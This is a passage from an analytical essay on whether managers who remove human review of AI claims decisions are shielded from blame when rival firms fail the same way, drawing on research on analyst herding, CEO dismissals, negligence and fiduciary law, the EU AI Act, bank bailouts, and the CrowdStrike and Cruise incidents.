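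Employers may also dismiss a manager for reasons unrelated to ability. Chevalier and Ellison estimate that replacing a manager after a bad year cut the resulting outflow of customers' money by about half, although the estimate became less certain when they allowed for the possibility that withdrawals influence dismissals. If a new manager reassures customers, a company can gain from the change even when it knows that the whole industry made the same mistake.

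### Analysts who forecast against the consensus

Being wrong alone is easier to study among stock analysts, because those covering the same company all forecast its earnings, which the company later publishes. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. Among equally accurate analysts, the inexperienced were also more likely to lose their jobs over bold forecasts, meaning those far from the consensus. Inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus, issued fewer timely forecasts and revised more often. A new head of claims could similarly wait to see what other insurers decide about human review.

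Age and experience are imperfect measures of career concerns, since experienced analysts may be bold because they have learned more. *How does reputational capital affect professional behavior?* (2019) tests cause and effect more directly by comparing analysts who ranked just high enough to become "all-stars" in an annual list with others who narrowly missed. The two groups should be about equally good, but the new all-stars became bolder, which supports the idea that a secure reputation frees people to depart from the consensus. This result also fits Yan's comparison of award-winning analysts with runners-up.

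The new all-stars' forecasts also became less accurate, which complicates the usual complaint that career fears suppress good judgment. The complaint has some support. Clement and Tse (2005) found in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting* that bold forecasts were generally more accurate than herding ones. But they also found that analysts with accurate records were more likely to be bold, so some bold forecasts may have been better because better analysts made them. A head of claims who no longer fears standing out might act on the results of a careful trial, or might stop worrying about mistakes.

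The direction in which someone departs from the consensus also matters. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that analysts who were more optimistic than the consensus made better career moves than equally accurate colleagues. For analysts covering shares that their employer was helping to sell, careers depended even more on optimism and less on accuracy. Employers seem to tolerate unusual opinions that make them money. By analogy, a head of claims who spends less on review than the rest of the industry may get more latitude than one who spends more, at least until something goes wrong.

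Some people who are already losing also have reason to gamble. Yin and Zhang's *Tournaments of Financial Analysts* found that analysts who were behind partway through the year were more likely than those ahead to become bolder for the rest of it, especially if they were inexperienced. Hong and colleagues found that inexperienced analysts were also the most at risk when they stood out from their peers. A head of claims who expects to miss this year's budget and lose the job anyway risks little by dropping human review, whatever other insurers do.

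### Chief executives in bad years for their industry

The evidence so far is about how managers are penalized for differing from their peers. Whether employers forgive shared losses is easier to study among chief executives, because boards and researchers can compare each company's share price with those of its competitors. Most research before Jenter and Kanaan's had found that boards allowed for how the industry performed. The largest study they cite covered 1,000 changes of chief executive between 1974 and 1986.

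In *CEO turnover and relative performance evaluation*, Jenter and Kanaan (2015) found the opposite with newer data. They collected 3,365 chief executive departures from 1993 to 2009 and classified 875 as forced. A fall in industry performance from the 90th to the 10th percentile doubled the probability that a chief executive would be forced out. Poor returns across the stock market had a smaller effect. On this evidence, boards dismiss chief executives partly for events outside their control.

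The result depends on separating the industry's part of a loss from the company's own. To do this, Jenter and Kanaan estimated how much a company's share return usually moves with the average return in its industry. When they let this relationship differ between industries, a one-point change in the industry's return went with a change of about 0.75 points in the company's, on average. At that rate, if the industry's return is 20 points below normal and the company's is 25 points below, they would attribute 15 points of the company's shortfall to the industry and 10 to the company itself.

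In the second step, they estimated how each part affected the rate at which boards forced out chief executives. If boards filtered out shared shocks completely, the industry's part would have no effect. Their *Internet Appendix* (2014) reports one set of estimates with coefficients of −2.6 for the company's own return and −1.4 for the industry's part. At those values, a 20-point loss specific to the company raises the rate of forced departures by about 68%, and a 20-point loss from the industry raises it by about 33%.

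So even the main evidence that boards punish chief executives for shared losses implies that such a loss raises the risk of dismissal only about half as much as a loss confined to the company. Jenter and Kanaan reject the theory that boards ignore shared losses, but the argument about human review requires only that boards punish them less. However, the difference almost disappeared when they measured performance by changes in operating profit instead of share returns. The coefficients were −4.6 for the company's own change and −4.3 for the industry's, though the second is less precise.

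The difference between those two results is large enough to change a decision. In the first section's invented example, a head of claims would lose $1.5 million if they failed alone and gain $40,000 a year from dropping human review, with a 4% annual chance of disaster. The manager drops review if a shared failure would cost them less than $1 million. The discount from share returns, applied crudely, lowers that cost to about $700,000, so the manager drops review. With the discount from operating profit, the cost stays near $1.4 million, so the manager keeps review.

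The protection a manager gets from failing alongside the industry also depends on how the manager compares with peers. In the 2006 version of their study, which covered 384 forced departures, Jenter and Kanaan found that bad industry performance raised the risk of dismissal almost only for chief executives who were also trailing their peers. Those ahead of their peers were no more likely to lose their jobs when the industry declined. The later appendix shows a similar pattern in the raw counts. Among chief executives doing worse than their industry, boards forced out 389 when industry returns were below the median and 270 when they were above it. Among those doing better than their industry, the numbers were 71 and 61.

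Jenter and Kanaan suggest that chief executives can defend themselves by pointing to competitors who are doing worse, a defense unavailable to those whose companies are behind. This seriously limits how much failing with the industry protects a manager. If the same fraud hits every insurer, some will still lose more than others, and their heads of claims may take little comfort from the industry-wide losses.

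### Why boards might dismiss people in a slump

Jenter and Kanaan considered whether chief executives might deserve some blame for their industry's troubles. In an industry with a few large companies, one company's aggressive pricing can hurt them all. But the effect also appeared among companies worth less than 1% of their industry, which are too small to hurt the others this way.

Jenter and Kanaan also considered whether boards learn more about a chief executive's quality in a slump than in a boom. In most of their 2006 estimates, a company's own performance mattered more when its industry was doing badly. But if this were mainly because boards learn more in slumps, industry performance should matter most for new chief executives, about whom boards know least. They found no sign of that in the appendix. They thought that the learning explanation and misplaced blame both remained possible.

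Under the learning explanation, a shared AI failure would not protect every manager's reputation equally. Several insurers might discover the same fault on the same day, and one might restore human review within hours because its staff still knew how to assess a claim. That recovery would raise its board's opinion of its head of claims and lower other boards' opinions of theirs, even though all the insurers had dropped human review.

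In *CEO Turnover in a Competitive Assignment Framework* (2010), Andrea Eisfeldt and Camelia Kuhnen argue that forcing out a chief executive after poor industry performance can be efficient even when the chief executive is not to blame. A change in the industry can turn a good match between a company and its chief executive into a bad one. A chief executive who was good at expanding an insurer, for example, may be the wrong person to shrink it. As Jenter and Lewellen summarize the logic in *Performance-induced CEO turnover* (2020), the match ends when it is worth less than what the company and the chief executive could get elsewhere.

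A manager can lose a job without losing a reputation. If an insurer replaces its head of claims because it now needs someone who can rebuild a department of human reviewers, other employers have no reason to think the old head incompetent. The departure can still be expensive. Fee, Hadlock and colleagues (2015) found in *Robust Models of CEO Turnover* that only about 5% of departing chief executives under 60 reappeared among the top four executives of another company in their database. For those who did, estimated pay in the new job was typically about 76% of pay in the old one. A manager deciding whether to drop human review would care about that loss even if the board didn't blame them for the failure.

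### Do boards really punish chief executives for their industry?

Fee and colleagues also dispute the finding that Eisfeldt and Kuhnen set out to explain. They point out that companies rarely admit to firing anyone, so researchers have to guess which departures were forced. A common method relies on press reports and, when those don't settle the question, on whether the chief executive was under 60. But when a company or its industry is doing badly, journalists may be more likely to report that the board forced someone out. That would create an apparent link between industry performance and forced departures even if boards' behavior never changed.

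The study used three definitions of forced departure, so that its results would not depend on one. In a sample of 60,816 company-years between 1991 and 2007, about 11% of chief executives left each year for reasons other than death, illness, a takeover or an immediate move to another company. In a subsample of larger companies, about 5% left each year with a severance payment or a consulting agreement, which suggests that the board wanted them gone. Press reports described a departure as forced in only about 1% of company-years.

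On the broadest definition, departures were nearly twice as common at companies with the worst returns relative to their industry as at those with the best. But on all three definitions, chief executives left at about the same rate in the worst-performing industries as in the best-performing ones. Fee and colleagues could find an industry effect with a particular statistical model, but it usually disappeared after small changes, such as giving less weight to extreme share returns. They concluded that boards filter out industry performance much as they should under the theory. In the published version, Fee, Hadlock and colleagues (2018) call the evidence for an industry effect "both weak and fragile".

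This is a strong reply, but the broadest definition mixes a small number of dismissals with many ordinary retirements, which could hide any tendency of boards to punish chief executives for bad industry years. In Jenter and Kanaan's appendix, departures that they classified as voluntary barely responded to industry returns in the year before. This mixing can't be the whole explanation, because Fee and colleagues found no clear difference in the narrower groups either. Their data also stop before the 2008 financial crisis, which Jenter and Kanaan's data include, but Jenter and Kanaan had already found the effect in the 2006 version of their study, using data ending in 2001.

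Later research has mostly confirmed that the labels "forced" and "voluntary" are unreliable. Gentry et al. (2021), in *Database of CEO Turnover*, compared three earlier datasets of dismissals and found correlations of only 0.43 to 0.62 between them. Jenter and Lewellen set the labels aside and estimated that 38% to 55% of departures would not have happened if performance had been good, about twice the share that earlier studies had called forced. Even supposedly voluntary departures rose from 6.8% a year among the best performers to 13.7% among the worst. However, Jenter and Lewellen measured performance relative to the industry, so their figures don't show whether a bad year for the whole industry causes anyone to lose their job.

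*Changing of the Guards* (Cvijanović, Gantchev and Hwang, 2018) found that companies with succession plans relied mainly on company-specific information when dismissing chief executives, which may explain part of the disagreement. Perhaps well-prepared boards compare the company with its competitors and other boards don't. The plans may not be the cause, since a careful board is likely both to plan for succession and to judge performance fairly. But the finding suggests that how much a manager is protected by failing alongside competitors depends on the board as well as on how many competitors fail.

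The dispute matters less to the argument about human review than it first appears, because chief executives face a real risk of dismissal after a loss either way. If Fee and colleagues are right, boards almost entirely forgive a chief executive for the industry's share of a loss. If Jenter and Kanaan are right, boards forgive perhaps half of that share when they look at share prices, and much less when they look at profits. exechange's *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* estimates that boards forced out or fired about three in ten of the chief executives who left between 2017 and 2025, a little above the 26% in Jenter and Kanaan's data.

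### An industry slump is not a shared mistake

All the evidence on chief executives concerns industry performance, which mostly doesn't result from anyone's decisions. A fall in demand for cars, for example, hurts every carmaker whatever its managers do. Removing human review is a decision, so if it goes badly, the board can ask who made it and on what evidence. A board that forgives a chief executive for a slump might therefore still punish one for a mistake that other companies also made. A board that blames chief executives for slumps would probably blame them for shared mistakes too.

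Relative performance evaluation can err in the other direction. If every insurer carelessly drops human review and each loses 4 points of profit margin, the formula treats the loss as a common shock and counts almost none of it against any manager. The board can't distinguish a shared mistake from shared bad luck by looking at results alone. To tell them apart, it would need to see what each manager knew at the time, such as the results of the trial.

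Companies in an industry also rarely all make the same decision. Suppose six of the eleven insurers drop review and lose 4 points each, while the other five keep it and have a normal year. The board of an insurer that dropped review should lower its estimate of its manager's ability by 0.50 points, compared with 0.08 if all eleven had failed and 0.92 if it had failed alone. The five that kept review provide evidence that the loss was avoidable. A manager who drops review along with most of the industry is therefore much less protected from blame than one who does so along with all of it, and a few dissenting companies can make managers across the industry more accountable.

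Jenter and Kanaan come closest to testing a shared decision in the 2006 version of their paper, where they ask whether boards were punishing chief executives for having moved into the wrong industry. Many companies may crowd into a fashionable business and suffer together when it declines. Jenter and Kanaan therefore compared each company with those that had been its competitors several years earlier. The effect of industry performance persisted, which counts against this explanation. The test does not show what boards do when a whole industry removes the same safeguard.

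### Who can count on safety in numbers

Failing with the industry probably gives the most protection to people like the young fund managers and inexperienced analysts. They have short track records, many others do the same job, and their employers can see when they depart from the norm. Established specialists need this protection less. A 45-year-old fund manager with an unusual level of fund-specific risk faced no clear penalty, and a newly ranked all-star analyst felt free to stand out.

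If Jenter and Kanaan are right, chief executives have weaker protection when their competitors fail too. They answer for the whole company, and its owners may want a change after a large loss even if every competitor has suffered one. A chief executive in that position may try to keep the job by dismissing the head of claims, which shows customers and shareholders that the company has acted and harms the chief executive less than resigning would.

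A shared failure protects a head of claims only if the board learns of competitors' failures before it dismisses someone. Like a young fund manager, a head of claims has counterparts at other companies and a superior who can ask what those counterparts are doing. But nobody publishes a daily ranking of heads of claims, and a board may learn the size of its own loss months before it learns that competitors lost as much.

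The studies of fund managers and analysts found that people with the most to fear for their careers stay close to whatever their peers are doing, which does not in itself favor removing human review. As long as most insurers have an employee sign each claim, a cautious young head of claims is safest keeping the signature, even if the AI system did well without it in a trial.

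## How courts, regulators and governments treat failures that many firms share

The head of claims answers to a board, but outsiders also judge the insurer. A customer harmed by an AI system's mistake can sue, a regulator can fine the company or suspend its license, and a government can sometimes rescue a failing company. If these outsiders are more lenient when many companies fail in the same way, a manager who follows the industry gains protection that the board alone might not give.

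### Common practice as evidence of care

Suppose an AI system at a health insurer refuses to authorize an urgent operation that a human reviewer would have approved, and the patient suffers lasting harm. The patient sues for negligence, which means failing to take the care a reasonable company would take. The insurer replies that most health insurers no longer have people review such refusals.

American courts often judge a firm's care by custom, the usual practice of its trade. But *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that custom can't excuse an unreasonable practice. The leading case is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 federal appeals court decision. Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper, 60 F.2d 737 (2d Cir. 1932)* reproduces Judge Learned Hand's opinion.

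In March 1928, two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. Around midnight, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have taken shelter. The weather bureau had broadcast a forecast of stronger winds earlier that evening, but neither tug picked it up because the only radios on board were the masters' own, and they didn't work. A gale blew up the next day, and each tug lost a barge.

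In The T.J. Hooper (1932), Judge Learned Hand held that a tug company was not excused for failing to supply radios just because most other tug companies did not supply them either. A whole trade, he wrote, "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

In a less often quoted passage that follows, Hand found that tug companies had no custom about radios, since one company supplied them and the others left the matter to their crews. He reasoned that when some companies have thought a device necessary, a court can at least say that they were right and the others too slack. So he could have decided the case without the broader principle. In the previous section's example, where six of eleven insurers drop human review and five keep it, a court could point to the five, just as a board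 could.

A patient has a harder case if all eleven have dropped review. Later courts have mostly treated custom as only some evidence of reasonable care. But a federal appeals court warned in 1996 against finding that a whole trade had lagged without good reason, according to the list of citing cases in Go Syfert. Courts do sometimes make that finding. In 1974, Washington State's highest court held eye doctors negligent for not testing a patient under 40 for glaucoma, although the profession did not routinely test people that young.

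The *Hooper* case also includes an example of herding. Four other tugs sheltered behind the breakwater that day. The first master decided to go in after hearing a midday forecast and seeing his barometer fall, and the other three followed, partly because of his example. Hand treated all four decisions as unusually good evidence of what impartial experts thought. The three followers had heard a forecast too, but Hand doubted that it alone would have persuaded them, so their decisions were weaker evidence than three independent ones. A court could make the same mistake about insurers that dropped review if it counted ten companies as ten independent judgments when nine had copied the first.

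*Operational Agency* (2026) extends Hand's reasoning to AI and treats human oversight as evidence that a developer took reasonable care. Unlike a tug owner who never bought a radio, an insurer that removes human review has already used the precaution and can't plausibly call it unknown or impractical. It has to argue that the reviewers were no longer worth their cost, and its own trial results would support that argument better than its rivals' example.

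A review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, argues that if courts judge AI producers by industry custom before responsible norms exist, the producers will escape liability for the harm they cause. *Reasonable AI* (Diamantis, 2025) proposes a different test, under which an AI system is negligent if it causes injury at a higher rate than people and AI systems doing the same work, taken together.

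That test would give firms very little protection for doing what other firms do. Suppose human reviewers wrongly refuse 10 requests in every 10,000 and AI systems wrongly refuse 20. If AI handles a tenth of all requests, the combined rate is 11 in 10,000, and if it handles nine-tenths, the rate is 19. The AI systems fail the test in both cases because their own rate is higher. They would pass only if no human reviewers were left anywhere, because the combined rate would then be 20.

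Lawyers are also starting to argue that too little use of AI can be careless. *What To Know As Legal Duty To Consider AI Takes Shape* (Frank and Costa, 2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, concluded in July 2026 that a professional can fall below the standard of care by failing to use AI. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites Westpac, a bank, and Crown, a casino company, which the authorities faulted for lacking adequate automated systems. These arguments for adopting AI do not extend to removing the people who check it.

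In the *Hooper* case, the tugs' owner had to pay, not the masters who sailed past the breakwater. A negligence suit likewise usually affects the head of a claims department indirectly, through whatever the company does after it loses. Directors and senior officers can be sued personally, but mainly by shareholders.

### What directors and officers owe the company

If a fraud ring takes $100 million from an insurer, the insurer's shareholders may sue its directors on the company's behalf. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, judges start from the business judgment rule, under which they presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that the decision served the company. Unless the shareholders rebut that presumption, the judges won't second-guess even a disastrous decision.

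Plaintiffs can rebut the business judgment rule's presumption by showing that the directors were grossly negligent in informing themselves. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court ruled against directors who had approved the sale of their company, Trans Union, after a meeting of about two hours and without properly studying the company's value.

This rule rewards a board for informing itself before it decides whether to drop human review. Directors who read the trial results, question the head of claims and then drop review are well protected even if no other insurer has done it. They are more exposed if they drop it because rivals have, without asking for the trial results. In the herding model, manager B could copy A and hide an unfavorable trial, but in a lawsuit the shareholders' lawyers can demand the trial records.

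The threat is weaker than it sounds, because Delaware lets companies excuse their directors from paying damages for careless decisions, and most large companies do. Directors are more exposed when they act in bad faith, which is also the test for breaching the duty of oversight set out in the 1996 *Caremark* case. That duty requires directors to make a genuine effort to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention, and not to knowingly ignore its warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board apparently had no process of its own for monitoring food safety. A 2023 decision involving McDonald's extended the duty to officers within their areas of responsibility, so it could apply to a head of claims who is senior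 enough.

Dropping human review does not breach the duty of oversight. But employees who sign claims also notice and report odd patterns, and if the company puts nothing in their place, the board may lose its main source of warnings. Showing that other boards had lost theirs too would not help the directors much. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a stricter standard, which judges a director by what a reasonable director with the available information systems would have detected. Under that standard, all directors are expected to detect more as monitoring tools improve, even if they never bought the tools.

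### Rules that take the choice away

Custom matters less once a legislature or regulator has required a precaution. In many American courts, breaking a rule written to prevent a certain kind of harm counts as negligence in itself when that harm occurs, so the judge does not consider whether the company behaved reasonably. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) proposes using this doctrine to police delegation to AI. Companies would file a record stating how long an AI system may act before someone reassesses it, how they will monitor it and what they will fall back on. A company that let the system run past that limit without reassessing it would have broken its own filed commitment, whatever its competitors were doing.

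Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, resist the tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, companies that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

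Companies do not have to comply with the high-risk rules yet. The rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that Cooley (2026) reports came into force on July 27. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 for systems built into products (Leaseurope, 2026). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, which include Articles 14 and 26.

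Even then, the head of claims could probably drop the employee's signature without breaking either article. The Act's list of stand-alone high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring, and risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but it does not mention paying claims. Article 14 also does not require a person to approve each decision. It requires oversight that suits the risk, the context and the system's autonomy. The article generally requires two people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it, but only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd.

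The rule does set a minimum level of oversight for banks that score borrowers. After December 2027, a manager at such a bank can't defend having no oversight by saying that every other bank had none. The manager can also cite the rule to turn down a budget cut, without having to argue that an able person would keep the reviewers. But an inspector can check that a reviewer exists more easily than whether the reviewer pays attention, so banks might follow one another in using reviewers who approve everything.

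Another approach is to name the person who will answer for a failure. As *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) points out, the lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for its contents, whichever tool drafted it. In British finance, the Senior Managers Regime requires companies to record which senior manager is responsible for each part of the business. It has covered banks since 2016 and insurers since 2018. If a company breaks a regulatory requirement in one of those parts, regulators can penalize the manager responsible, provided they show that the manager didn't take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position.

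Evidence on the effects of Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime is limited. When the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks and insurers, evaluated the regime in 2020, the large majority of firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved people's behavior, but firms have an obvious reason to tell their supervisor this. Fines on individuals have been rare, but one case resembles the problem of relying on an AI supplier. In 2018, TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer platform run by a sister company, and many of them could not use their accounts. In 2023 the authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure that the bank supervised this supplier and checked that it was ready.

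A fine like Abarca's, about $100,000, would barely affect the head of claims in the first section's example, who gained $40,000 a year by dropping review. Once other insurers had dropped theirs, the expected cost of doing so was $20,000 a year. With a 4% annual chance of disaster, the fine would raise that cost by only $4,000. To change the decision, the regulator would have to add more than $500,000 to the cost of a shared failure. A public finding of carelessness might do that by putting off future employers.

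TSB also failed alone, so the case doesn't show how the authority would treat a manager whose supplier had let down the whole industry. The "reasonable steps" standard still leaves room to argue from industry custom, and a manager whose counterparts had all accepted the same supplier's assurances would surely do so. Holding one named person responsible can also make that person too cautious. A head of claims whose name is on the regulator's file has a reason to keep every human sign-off, including those that serve no purpose.

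### Why banks may choose to fail together

Governments sometimes go beyond leniency and rescue companies that fail together. Acharya and Yorulmazer argue in *Too many to fail* (2007) that such rescues give banks a reason to make the same mistakes as one another. They lay out the argument most clearly in a companion paper, *Cash-in-the-Market Pricing and Optimal Resolution of Bank Failures* (2006), which allows for any number of banks.

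Each bank first chooses whether to lend to an industry that other banks also lend to or to one that no other bank lends to. Its loans are then either repaid in full or not at all, and if they are not repaid, the bank fails.

The failed banks' assets are then sold. Surviving banks can run them better than outside investors can, but have only their recent profits to spend. If few banks fail, the survivors bid against one another and pay full value. If many fail, the survivors run short of cash, and the price falls until it is low enough to attract outside investors.

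Rescuing a bank costs public money, so the government lets failed banks close as long as the surviving banks can absorb them. Once outsiders start buying failed banks, the resulting waste means society loses less if the government rescues some of the banks and leaves their owners in charge.

Banks anticipate how the government will treat failures when they choose where to lend. Suppose two banks each lend to one industry, and each industry has an independent 10% chance of collapsing and bringing down its lenders. If both banks fail, the government rescues them, and each bank's owners keep a stake worth $60 million. If only one fails, its owners get nothing, and the survivor gains $30 million by buying its assets cheaply. If the banks lend to the same industry, they always fail together, so each bank's owners can expect 10% of $60 million, or $6 million, from the rescue. If they lend to different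 industries, both fail only 1% of the time, and each bank has a 9% chance of surviving while the other fails. Each bank's owners can then expect $0.6 million from rescues and $2.7 million from buying the other bank's assets, or $3.3 million in total. The banks therefore choose the same industry, which raises the chance of both failing at once from 1% to 10%.

The outcome in this example depends on whether a rescue is worth more than the bargain. The government could make a rescue less attractive by taking most of the owners' shares, but owners with too small a stake no longer have a reason to run the bank well. It could announce that it will never rescue anyone, but the banks know that it will change its mind in a crisis. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the policy that is best beforehand is no longer best once the crisis arrives. Acharya and Yorulmazer also find that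 small banks have a stronger incentive to herd than large ones.

Governments seem to behave as the model assumes. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite a study of 33 banking crises between 1977 and 2002. When a single bank failed, the authorities usually looked for a private solution, with losses falling on shareholders, managers and sometimes creditors. In general crises, they supported banks and very rarely closed them. Wagner and Zeng (2024), in *Too-Many-To-Fail and the Design of Bailout Regimes*, also cite a study of developing countries, where regulators were more lenient toward a failing bank if the whole banking system was weak. These studies are good evidence that rescues happen but weaker evidence that banks choose their loans with a rescue in mind, since banks may lend to the same industry simply because it looks profitable.

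The remedies reward banks for being different. Acharya and Yorulmazer would have the government lend money to the surviving banks so that they can buy the failed ones. This costs the public no more than rescues and makes survival more valuable. In the example, the two banks would lend to different industries if buying the failed bank were a bargain worth more than $60 million. Wagner and Zeng would assign banks in advance to two groups, each with its own type of investment, and rescue a bank only when its own group's investment had failed. A bank that left its group to invest as most others did would get no help. Under the scheme in *Let the Worst One Fail*, the government supports the banks that performed best and closes the worst, so every bank still has a reason to do better than the others.

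### Firms that rely on the same AI supplier

Part of this argument carries over to insurers that all use the same AI model to pay claims. Like banks that lend to the same industry, they share an exposure, so a single fault can affect them all. Keeping each insurer small would not help. The Minneapolis Fed, one of the regional banks of the US central bank, makes this point about banks, arguing that many small ones with identical investments would put the same pressure on a government as one large one.

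Regulators may also find it hard to punish many firms at once. If one insurer's AI system goes wrong, a regulator can order the insurer to stop automated payments, and its customers can go elsewhere. If thirty insurers have the same fault, the same order would leave millions of people waiting for money, and the few unaffected insurers could not take them all on. The regulator is then more likely to set a deadline for repairs than to suspend any of the insurers.

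But most companies have no reason to expect a rescue, and without one the model's prediction reverses. In the two-bank example without the $60 million, lending to the same industry brings the owners nothing when that industry collapses, while lending to different industries still brings them $2.7 million from bargains. Similarly, an insurer that kept its reviewers, or bought its AI system from a different supplier, could win customers when its rivals failed. Its owners should want it to differ from its rivals unless the common supplier is so much cheaper or better that it justifies the risk.

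The head of claims may have different incentives from the owners. In the banking model, the owners run the bank themselves. A salaried manager gets little of the profit from rivals' customers, and in the herding model being right alone did little for a manager's reputation. But keeping a job after a shared failure matters a great deal to that manager. So managers may have a reason to fail together even in industries where owners do not, although that reason comes from forgiving boards and not from the government.

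### Delta and the CrowdStrike update

The closest recent case to a fault in a shared AI model is the defective update to ordinary security software that the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent its customers on July 19, 2024. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The major American airlines all had to stop flying, and most recovered within days. Travel Weekly's *DOT ends inquiry of CrowdStrike crash that plagued Delta* reports that American Airlines canceled only 51 mainline flights the day after the update.

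Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights over five days after the CrowdStrike outage, compared with about 1,500 at United, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026). ABC News' *US is investigating Delta's flight cancellations and faltering response* reports that by the following Tuesday, almost two in every three flights canceled nationwide were Delta's. Transportation Secretary Pete Buttigieg opened an investigation that day into Delta's treatment of its passengers, not the failure of its computers.

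Delta attributed its difficulties to relying more heavily on Windows than other airlines did. About 60% of its most important programs, including the backups, ran on Windows, and staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. Fortune (2024) reported that four days into the crisis, Delta was still trying to repair the program that assigns crews to flights. CrowdStrike and Microsoft instead blamed Delta's outdated systems and its refusal of help, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*.

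The common cause did not protect Delta from scrutiny, because the other airlines had shown how quickly a company could recover. Jenter and Kanaan found something similar among chief executives. A bad year in the industry put their jobs at risk mainly if they were also behind their competitors. A shared fault makes companies easy for outsiders to compare, since they all face the same problem at the same time.

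The Transportation Department closed its investigation of Delta in June 2026 without seeking penalties, having concluded that the airline gave prompt refunds and adequate help. Delta thanked the department for recognizing "the catastrophic circumstances we faced as an industry", which is a clear example of the shared-failure defense. But that defense may not have decided the matter, because the administration had changed since 2024 and the department also mentioned the president's instruction that enforcement should serve the public interest.

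Delta sued its supplier, CrowdStrike, in October 2024 to recover a loss it put at more than $500 million. It alleged, among other things, that CrowdStrike had released the update without proper testing or a gradual rollout. A lawyer for CrowdStrike had already put the company's liability at less than $10 million, according to the Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024). In May 2025 a Georgia judge let much of the suit go ahead, including the claim of gross negligence, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). Passengers have also sued both companies. An insurer that tries to blame its AI supplier can expect years of similar litigation.

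Ed Bastian at Delta and George Kurtz at CrowdStrike were both still chief executives a year after the outage. Delta's chief operating officer, Mike Spanos, left within weeks, but it was to become chief executive of the restaurant company Bloomin' Brands.

### Cruise after its accident

Cruise, General Motors' self-driving taxi company, had a failure that no other firm shared. On October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped. According to Cruise, the car then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her.

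Cruise's leaders concentrated on correcting news reports that their car had caused the original accident. They did not tell the press or the public that the car had dragged a pedestrian, even after they knew. California's regulators said the company had also withheld the part of the video that showed the dragging. The state suspended Cruise's license to operate without drivers, and Cruise then grounded its fleet nationwide.

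Kyle Vogt, the chief executive and co-founder, resigned in November, as did his co-founder Daniel Kan. In December Cruise dismissed nine other executives, including chief operating officer Gil West, the chief legal counsel and the head of government affairs (Axios, *GM's Cruise fires key leaders amid robotaxi investigations*, 2023). The company also cut almost a quarter of its workforce. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. It criticized a failure of leadership and an "us-versus-them" mentality, according to Rogerson's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that the investigators concluded Cruise's officials had told regulators too little but had not set out to deceive them.

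The contrast with Delta fits the theory of shared blame, but two cases can't prove it. They differ in other ways that might explain the outcome just as well. Cruise's car badly injured someone, while Delta's passengers mostly lost time and money. Cruise was also already in trouble, having halved its fleet after a collision with a fire truck in August. Most importantly, it lost regulators' trust by withholding information. The dismissal of its lawyer and its head of government affairs suggests that General Motors cared at least as much about how Cruise handled the accident as about its decision to run cars without drivers. If Cruise had shown regulators everything on the first day, its executives might have kept their jobs even though their company had failed alone.

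Failing alone did not end all of their careers either. West became chief executive of the car rental company Hertz in April 2024, less than four months after Cruise dismissed him. Vogt started a robotics company and had raised $150 million for it by May. Both had long records that investors and employers could weigh against a few bad months at Cruise. West, for example, had been chief operating officer of Delta for six years. A head of claims in a first senior job would have a much shorter record.

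## Whether delegating to AI moves blame away from the manager

After a large loss, a head of claims can tell the board that other insurers made the same choice and lost money too, or that the AI system approved the bad payments. These two excuses are easy to confuse because a manager who drops human review along with the rest of the industry can use both, but each can hold without the other. If a fraud ring fools the employees who approve claims at a dozen insurers, the manager can point to the other insurers' losses but not to an AI system. Only the second excuse is available to a manager whose insurer was alone in letting an AI system pay claims without review, and whose system paid the fraud ring.

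Pointing to other insurers protects a manager only after they have dropped review, but even the first manager to drop it could blame the machine. In the first section's example, the head of claims would drop review without waiting for other insurers if blaming the machine cut the $1.5 million cost of failing alone by more than a third. Observers might instead judge a manager more harshly for delegating to a machine, but the head of claims would return to review only if this doubled the $500,000 cost of a shared failure.

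### Punishment after a machine's mistake

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports the experiment most favorable to the idea that delegating to a machine deflects blame. The researchers gave 149 people at a German university five minutes to solve ten logic puzzles. Each participant then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would count toward someone else's pay. That person earned extra money if one of the ten answers, drawn at random, was correct. For about half of the participants the delegate was another participant, and for the rest it was an algorithm. The researchers set the algorithm to make as many mistakes as the people in the room and showed participants a chart of its errors, so nobody had reason to think it better or worse than a person.

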